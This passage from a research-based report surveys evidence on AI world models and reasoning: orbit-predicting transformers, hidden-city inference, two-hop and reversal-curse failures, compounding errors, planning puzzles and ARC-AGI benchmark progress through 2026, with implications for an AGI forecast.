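A planet's path reveals little about its own mass, so the transformer might have failed for lack of information. The fine-tuning data therefore included two true forces from each test orbit. Because the masses don't change during an orbit, the transformer only had to work out the distance. For comparison, a very simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force by looking up the most similar cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all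 five samples. This shows that the task was possible with the right information, but the simple method had an easier job because the transformer had to infer the state from the path.

General-purpose models also made mostly poor predictions in a smaller version of the experiment. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the orbit but called the forces "outcomes", and the models had to predict the rest. Multiplying each known outcome by the squared distance gives roughly the same number, so a model that noticed this could have worked out all the others. Symbolic regression did find simpler formulas for these models' predictions than for the small transformer's.

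This result bears more directly on AGI because Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. They could have stated the law but failed to apply it, which suggests a gap between recalling a fact and recognizing where it is useful. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the researchers didn't fine-tune the models. The models also had to write out hundreds of small numbers, which a person with a computer would do with a short program.

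### Changing the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest that the orbit network's failure owed a lot to how it received positions during training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this layout only roughly (R² of 0.86). Without accurate positions, it couldn't have calculated accurate distances or forces.

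Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler simulation, with one planet and positions as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the earlier positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own mistakes. What the networks then represented depended on how many earlier positions they could use:

- With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).
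- With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

The first kind of network resembles Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that has only the last two positions must work out the acceleration to make an accurate prediction. One that has 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which turned out to be more accurate.

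So a good predictor may lack Newton's law because another coherent model suits its task better. This makes the original result less damning, but Newton's law still didn't become the network's main method until the researchers removed the alternative. Linear probes can read the force from Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network, but they didn't repeat the original fine-tuning test, so the network may not be any better at using the force for new tasks.

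More data and larger networks may be slow to solve the problem without such changes. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues found that more training data improved the network's layout of space, but with diminishing returns when there were 7,000 tokens. Using fewer tokens helped greatly, while making the activation lists longer hardly helped.

An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so next-token training does little to make it keep a compact summary of the current state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer alongside a small second network that had to predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. This is possible only if the current activations contain everything relevant about the past. The paper proves that a network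 that predicted both next tokens and next activations perfectly would have such a summary at every step. On benchmarks that included world modelling and planning, it reports significant gains over ordinary next-token training in accuracy and in how compactly the transformer represented the past.

Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether a better world model improves a system's performance on its task. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports that transformers explicitly trained to track the state of a Rubik's cube solved significantly more cubes after reinforcement learning than those trained only on solutions.

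*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found that learning to predict the results of actions correctly did little to help AI agents complete tasks in two text environments. Training agents to make these predictions can improve their performance, so the researchers checked where the gains came from by training some agents on wrong results and others with random rewards. Correct results made agents much better at predicting their environment, but had a much smaller effect on how many tasks they completed. A cube solver has to know the state of the cube to choose a good move, while an agent in a text environment can often look at what happened.

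### Naming a hidden city

Large language models have done better at a different kind of transfer. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places given code names such as "City 50337". A training document might give City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. One distance only narrows the location to a circle, but several together identify it as Paris.

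Paris was never named in the fine-tuning data, which contained only questions about distances and directions. The researchers also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden ones, and slightly altered the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized. They then asked the fine-tuned model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning. Across five hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

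Other tasks had less geographical content. After training on input-output pairs from unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 could often define a simple one, such as x + 14, and find the input that produced a given output. It could also do this for x + 883, which is probably rare in ordinary text. In another task, models trained only on individual coin flips assigned a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 when the coin's true bias was 0.8 than when it was 0.7.

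The ability was unreliable, however. GPT-3.5 had trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When asked to apply one learned function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even after practice on examples with other functions. It also needed about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all in a dataset made for the purpose. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability improves with scale, but the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

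*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes several similar results. Models can describe a behaviour they learned in training, even when the training data contain only examples of it. They also learn more from sources that the rest of their training data show to be reliable.

GPT-3.5 probably succeeded where the orbit network failed partly because its earlier training had given it a representation of Paris, connected to France, food and distances from other cities. Fine-tuning may only have had to link a new name to that representation, whereas the orbit network had no such representation of force. If this is right, models should recognize familiar structure in new data more easily than they discover structure that nobody has described to them. The experiment with o3 and the other large models suggests that even recognition can fail, although those models saw only ten known values, while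 GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on thousands of examples.

### From small networks to current systems

The taxi and orbit networks are most like the specialized models that scientists train on protein or gene sequences. The orbit experiment is a serious warning for scientists who hope to learn new biology from such models, because a model could predict sequences almost perfectly without containing a general law that anyone could extract or apply elsewhere.

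The experiments provide less evidence about current general-purpose systems. The taxi network was trained only on directions, whereas a current system has been trained on text about Manhattan and can call a route planner. It can also write down a hypothesis about unfamiliar data, run a program to test it, and keep the result in its notes.

These aids wouldn't help if the system didn't detect that it needed them. In an unfamiliar workplace, for example, an agent might have to work out from scattered messages that one manager approves purchases and another approves contracts. If it didn't, it might send a request to the wrong person without checking. Tests of full systems should look for this kind of mistake. The direct evidence on this question for large models comes from a few seating puzzles and five solar systems, and the models tested are now old.

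The failures were likely whether or not the sufficiency hypothesis (S) is true. The taxi, Othello and orbit results come from overlapping teams that used similar methods, so it is safer to treat them as one finding. If that finding had a 95% chance of appearing with S false and an 80% chance with S true, the forecast for AGI by 2030 in the running example would fall from 48% to 46%. If the success with hidden cities had a 60% chance of appearing with S true and a 50% chance with S false, it would bring the forecast back to 48%.

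A more informative test would put a current system, with its usual tools, in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws. Once it could predict what happens there, researchers would give it a different task that depends on the same laws, such as designing a machine. Several generations of systems might be three times as likely to predict well but fail the second task if S is false as if it is true. With that ratio, seeing this result would lower the forecast to 33%.

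## Combining learned facts and operations

In the experiments with unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 often learned each function but struggled to apply one to the output of another. It lacked compositional generalization, the ability to solve new problems by combining known facts or operations in ways that did not appear in training.

Models have similar trouble with facts. Suppose a model knows that performer("Imagine") = John Lennon and that spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono. If it generalizes compositionally, it can also work out spouse(performer("Imagine")), even if its training data never combined those two facts. Researchers call this a two-hop question, with John Lennon as the bridge. They measure failures with the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong although it gets both halves right:

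gap = P(wrong on the whole question | right on both halves)

Some of these failures happen only in a single pass. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model gives a wrong name when it has to answer at once, but correctly answers Yoko Ono if it can first write that John Lennon performed the song. Other failures remain even when the model writes out every step, which makes them more worrying for a full system.

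### Multiplication in 2023

The best-known evidence of failures that written steps didn't fix comes from *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They described each problem as a computation graph, with a node for each value and arrows to it from the earlier values it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, add the 6 to 7 × 4 to get 34, and put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The graph for the "Imagine" question is much smaller, with one arrow from the song to John Lennon and one from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

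GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning it on fully worked solutions gave the same result. It couldn't simply memorize the answers, since there are 810,000 possible problems with two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion with two five-digit numbers.

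Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. When a model got a problem right, the parts of its calculation had appeared in training much more often than when it got one wrong. Models also picked up shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. On one size of problem not in the training data, 82.3% of correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

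The evidence about fragments is a correlation, and problems made of common fragments may be easier for other reasons. But the mistakes in the written steps are hard to explain if the model derives its answer from those steps.

These results come from the models of early 2023. A year later, other researchers trained a model to do arithmetic with only a small fraction of the written steps by removing the steps gradually, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) recounts. A system that can run code doesn't need to learn multiplication, because one line of Python gives the exact product. So the 59% figure is weak evidence of what a current system can calculate, with or without tools.

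### How errors compound

*Faith and Fate* also makes a more general argument that would apply to any long chain of steps. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small ε is. At 95% accuracy per step, for example, the chance of making no mistakes falls from 46% over 15 steps to 0.6% over 100.

This assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Dziri and colleagues also consider a model that has some chance c, at each step after a mistake, of getting back to a correct value. If sₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

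sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

In the long run, this settles at c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. The table uses the formula with ε at 5%. The last two rows show a different kind of correction, in which the system checks each step before going on and redoes it if the check finds a mistake. These rows assume the check never rejects a correct step.

| Error correction | On track after 15 steps | After 100 steps |
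|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.6% |
| 5% chance of recovery per step | 60% | 50% |
| 20% chance of recovery per step | 80% | 80% |
| Check catches 90% of mistakes | 92% | 59% |
| Check catches 99% of mistakes | 99% | 95% |

Dziri and colleagues argue that c, the chance of reaching the right answer after an error, is tiny in tasks like multiplication, because a model that has carried the wrong digit is unlikely to get the right answer by accident. That is reasonable for a model that never revises its work, but a coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message has a much higher c. The paper itself recommends methods that let models refine their answers.

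The table is probably too optimistic in treating mistakes as independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may repeat its mistake when it checks its work. For a forecast, the important quantity is therefore how often a system notices its own mistakes on real tasks. Accuracy per step, measured without checking, can make feasible long projects look impossible.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail at a two-hop question because it can't retrieve one of the facts in the direction the question requires. For example, a model that has learned that John Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono might be unable to name Yoko Ono's husband.

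Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about made-up people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and the description in the same order. When the description had come first in training, GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, it scored 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. In that reverse test, where it was given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

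A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but for the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Training to protect people's privacy might explain some of GPT-4's failures, but Llama models without such training also did much better in one direction than the other.

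The reversal curse affects recall from the weights; models easily infer that B is A when the prompt states that A is B. The curse also depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

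### Two facts in a single pass

Questions about real people are a poor test of two-hop reasoning, because web pages about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, and a model could associate the song with her directly, without going through John Lennon. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the single facts. For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets.

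The models learned the individual facts and mostly answered new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. This failure depended heavily on how the models had learned the facts. When both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt, Llama 3 could sometimes combine them without written steps.

Llama 3 also had some success when only one of the two facts was made up. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right. It recalled the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

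Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts. The training data included all the facts and many two-hop combinations of them. After 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly but got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100%.

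This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* adds that networks often become simpler internally as they grok, which suggests that they have replaced many memorized answers with a general method. But the method that Wang and colleagues' network learned was limited. The researchers had left 5% of the single facts out of all the two-hop training examples. The network learned these facts individually, but even after two million training steps it could not combine them with one another.

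### Why the second hop fails

These failures may come from the order in which a transformer uses its layers. For the "Imagine" question, it seems to work like this:

1. Early layers look up who performed "Imagine" and produce an internal representation of John Lennon.
2. Attention heads carry that information to the end of the question.
3. Later layers look up John Lennon's spouse.

The text passes through the layers only once. If the fact about Lennon's marriage is stored only in early layers, the network can't retrieve it after identifying him, because those layers have already run. When someone asks directly about John Lennon's spouse, his name is in the text from the start, so the early layers can retrieve the fact.

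Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this sequence in six Llama and Pythia models. They then copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the network another chance to look up the second fact. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A single fixed choice would correct fewer, because the best choice could differ from question to question. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the model failed than when it succeeded. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

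Late retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if it were, facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so their models should have answered about half the questions correctly. The researchers also forced Llama 3 to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and the model still failed.

They suggest instead that the bridge is in the wrong form. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the network to output the name "Hay", but the second hop needs Hay as the starting point of another lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this in a small transformer. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, even when the first fact had never been part of a two-hop example.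 It always failed if the second fact had only appeared alone. For such facts, the early layers found the answer and the later layers just converted it into output, so the later layers never learned to look anything up from a bridge.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the design so the network ran the same layers twice. It could now use all its facts for either hop, and it generalized to every type of two-hop question in their tests.

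Large commercial models can sometimes do both hops without such changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They traced how features inside the model influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered Sacramento.

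The tracing also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose examples where it worked. So the experiment shows that a production model can reason in two hops in a single pass, but not how often it does.

### Two-hop questions in 2026

Newer models are much better at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The model had to answer immediately.

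| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | near chance |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with written reasoning | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. These contain no information about the answer but give the network more positions at which to compute. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated its scores at a little under 10%.

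Greenblatt also checked a January 2023 suggestion by the AI researcher Leo Gao that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. One of Gao's test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts.

How well models combine facts still depends on the kind of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports that the best models it tested could combine 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Smaller models also remain weak. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and told them which other people were born in the same years, then asked when one of the others was born. Even the best models with eight billion parameters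 and a trillion training tokens got only about half of these questions right, while guessing would get a third right.

Longer chains may stay difficult in a single pass. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that as the number of hops increases, a small transformer needs exponentially more training data and linearly more layers. Because a model can usually write out another hop in a sentence, developers have little reason to train for long chains in a single pass, except to save time. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes one attempt to save time this way, which was about as accurate as written reasoning on two-hop questions, and faster.

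### What remains when a system can write and look things up

The two-hop failures occur mostly when models have to answer in a single pass. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right when it could reason in writing, which is close to the most its accuracy on the individual facts would allow. Its single-pass scores were lower than those of the older Opus 4, so developers can release a new model that is worse at answering two-hop questions in a single pass without much effect on users.

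Written reasoning helps less with the reversal curse. A model that can't recall that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise may have to guess possible sons and check each one's mother. But a web search or an entry in the system's notes would supply the fact, and a calculator is enough for multiplication.

Compounding errors are different because they can ruin a written chain of reasoning or a long project with tools. They bear on the sufficiency hypothesis (S) to the extent that current systems fail to notice their mistakes, and *Faith and Fate* didn't test whether they do. The single-pass failures were likely whether or not S is true. If their probability was 95% if S is false and 90% if S is true, they would lower the forecast for AGI by 2030 in the running example from 48% to 47%.

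One reason to give them slightly more weight is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, models can't write out their reasoning during pretraining, when they acquire most of their knowledge. A model might therefore read about a drug's side effect in one paper and a disease's cause in another without storing any connection between them. If a researcher asks about the connection, the model can work it out in writing. Otherwise, it has to notice by itself that the two facts belong together. Two-hop tests don't measure that ability, because the question always names the facts to combine.

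## Planning and unfamiliar puzzles

Critics often argue that language models only succeed on problems that resemble their training data. Researchers test this by changing details of a familiar problem that shouldn't affect the answer, or by inventing new puzzles. Some of the failures became famous as proof that models can't reason. Newer models do much better on most of these tests, so there is now a record of how long such failures last and what fixes them.

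### Stacking blocks

In *PlanBench* (2022), Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their co-authors tested whether language models can plan, mainly with problems about rearranging blocks. Suppose block B is on block A, block C is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on C. A correct plan is to unstack B from A, put B down, pick up A and stack it on C. GPT-4 failed most of the tests with blocks.

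Textbooks have used such problems for decades, so a model could succeed by recalling similar plans instead of working one out. The researchers therefore wrote a version that replaces the key words with unrelated ones, so the plan above becomes "feast B from A, succumb B, attack A, overcome A from C". A prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) gives the rule that attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony" and causes "pain". In ordinary words, you can pick up a block if nothing is on top of it, it is on the table and your hand is empty. You are then holding the block. A system that planned purely from the stated rules would do equally well on both versions.

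Models before late 2024 solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems. OpenAI then released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On a second kind of planning problem, it solved 94% of the ordinary versions and 52% of the disguised ones.

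Misleading word meanings can't have been the main difficulty in the disguised test. Words like "attack" and "pain" could mislead a model for reasons unrelated to planning, and Google's safety filter blocked a Gemini 1.5 Pro response to one of these problems after rating it a medium risk for dangerous content. But when the researchers used random strings of letters instead, earlier models solved none of the problems, and o1-preview solved 37.3%, fewer than with the misleading words. o1-preview therefore still relied partly on familiar wording.

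It also did poorly on bigger problems, solving fewer than a quarter of 110 that used ordinary words. The amount of reasoning it wrote didn't track how much searching a problem required, which suggests that it wasn't searching systematically. Ordinary planning programs do, and renaming the actions doesn't affect them. A language model that can run such a program only has to translate the problem into the program's input format.

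### School mathematics with altered questions

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper from Apple, turned 100 questions from a standard set of school math problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorized the originals. But the drop was small for the strongest models, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

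Adding a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer had a much larger effect. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 points for o1-preview.

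School math problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a pupil who has done hundreds of them might also make the mistake of using one. A model that assumes every detail is relevant has learned a convention of school math, and can reason correctly about everything else. But the assumption would cause problems at work, where most emails and documents contain details that are irrelevant to the task.

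The test is now a poor guide to whether models can do mathematics at all, because that ability has been measured directly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. A proof like that is weaker evidence about whether models ignore distractions, because mathematicians usually state their problems without any.

### The Illusion of Thinking

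*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by another team at Apple in June 2025, tests whether written reasoning had solved the problem or only postponed it. It compares reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using four puzzles that researchers can make larger step by step. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

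On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Giving the models the correct algorithm didn't prevent this.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was an early reply. Its human author, who signs as Alex, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes two main objections:

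- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, but the scoring counted the models as failing.
- The test required every move in writing. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. Models can produce only so much text, and some stopped early and explained that the list was too long. A short program prints the same list, and models could write that program.

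The first objection is correct. The second explains the failures on the largest towers, but accuracy had already begun to collapse at around eight disks, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the limit.

Compounding errors could explain much of the rest. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never goes back to fix a mistake, it will finish 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. A model that has learned the method but makes occasional mistakes would therefore be expected to collapse suddenly as disks are added. Such mistakes would also explain why the algorithm didn't help.

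The hardest finding to explain this way is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves but failed river crossings that take 11. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* attributes such differences to the puzzles, since the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a river crossing requires the solver to try possibilities and back out of dead ends. The Apple team suspected instead that the models had seen few large river crossings in training. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

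### ARC's visual puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. He argued that with enough training data, a developer can make a system perform well at almost any single skill, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

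Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, each first grid might contain several grey shapes, and the second might be the same except that the largest shape is red. Most people see the rule at once. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object, so a large store of facts shouldn't help.

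For years language models did badly on this first set, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Specialized programs did better, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, according to ARC Prize (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). In ARC Prize's published results as of late November 2026, several models score 98.5%.

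ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles use the same format and often combine several rules. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts. The winner of that year's competition, which requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24%. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and that a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per puzzle. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

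Much cheaper systems also caught up. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model and four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs that turn one grid into the other, and another step reviewed their solutions. Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements rather than any one idea.

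### Games without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents ARC-AGI-3 as the first major change of format since 2019. The benchmark consists of 135 simple video games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and chooses from a list of actions, without being told what the actions do or how to win. Every game has several levels, and later ones build on what the player should have learned. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

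The scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes to finish a level with a baseline from people who were also new to the game:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The Decoder gives the example of an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10, and so scores 1% instead of 10%. An AI that finished every level in twice as many actions as people would get only 25%, so low scores on this scale can understate progress.

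When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right side and dip it in paint to copy a small picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one button turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never worked out that it should use them together to make the picture. ARC Prize calls this pattern "true local effect, false world model" and found it more often than any other.

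In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken theory of what clicking did. The second level depended on what clicking actually did, but the model kept its theory and never recovered. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning gravity had the same weakness, but Opus 4.7 was a large general-purpose model that could reason in writing. In the spring of 2026, these recordings were probably the best evidence that incoherent world models still limited what leading systems could do.

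It soon became much less persuasive. The table shows ARC-AGI-3 scores in two setups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, software condenses it.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept |
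|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The second setup followed an objection from OpenAI, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard test handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its reasoning. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels of the paint game. No leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

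Other researchers got better results from existing models by changing the procedure the models followed. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what had already happened, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games this way, when no model had an official score above 8% on the private ones. The public games are somewhat easier, and the researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better score, but these advantages are far too small to explain the gain. The language models could already build accurate models of the games when prompted to write their theories down and test them.

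GPT-6 Astra did this without a specialized program around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the current state. It needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The whole test cost about $19,000 with reasoning kept and $26,000 with notes only. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses to play one game costs less than a tenth of a cent. Thinking longer made the notes-only test cheaper because Astra wasted fewer actions. At medium effort, that test cost $48,000 and Astra scored 38.6%.

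Astra's notes come close to what Marcus has long said language models lack, an explicit representation of the world that a system can update. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the notes "extraordinarily vindicating" for his campaign for symbolic world models. He accepts that the advance looks genuine, but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize is also cautious. The games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI.

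The scores with reasoning kept are the better guide for forecasting full systems, since any company that sells an agent can let it keep its reasoning. The lower scores also matter, because they suggest that models are still unreliable at choosing what to write down for later, a skill that a project lasting weeks may depend on.

### What happened to the best-known failures

The table below includes some failures from earlier sections, such as the errors in multiplication that *Faith and Fate* reported.

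| Failure | Reported | Largely overcome | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2019 | 2024 | Reinforcement learning, written reasoning and a lot of computing power |
| Stacking up to five blocks | 2022 | 2024 | Reinforcement learning and written reasoning |
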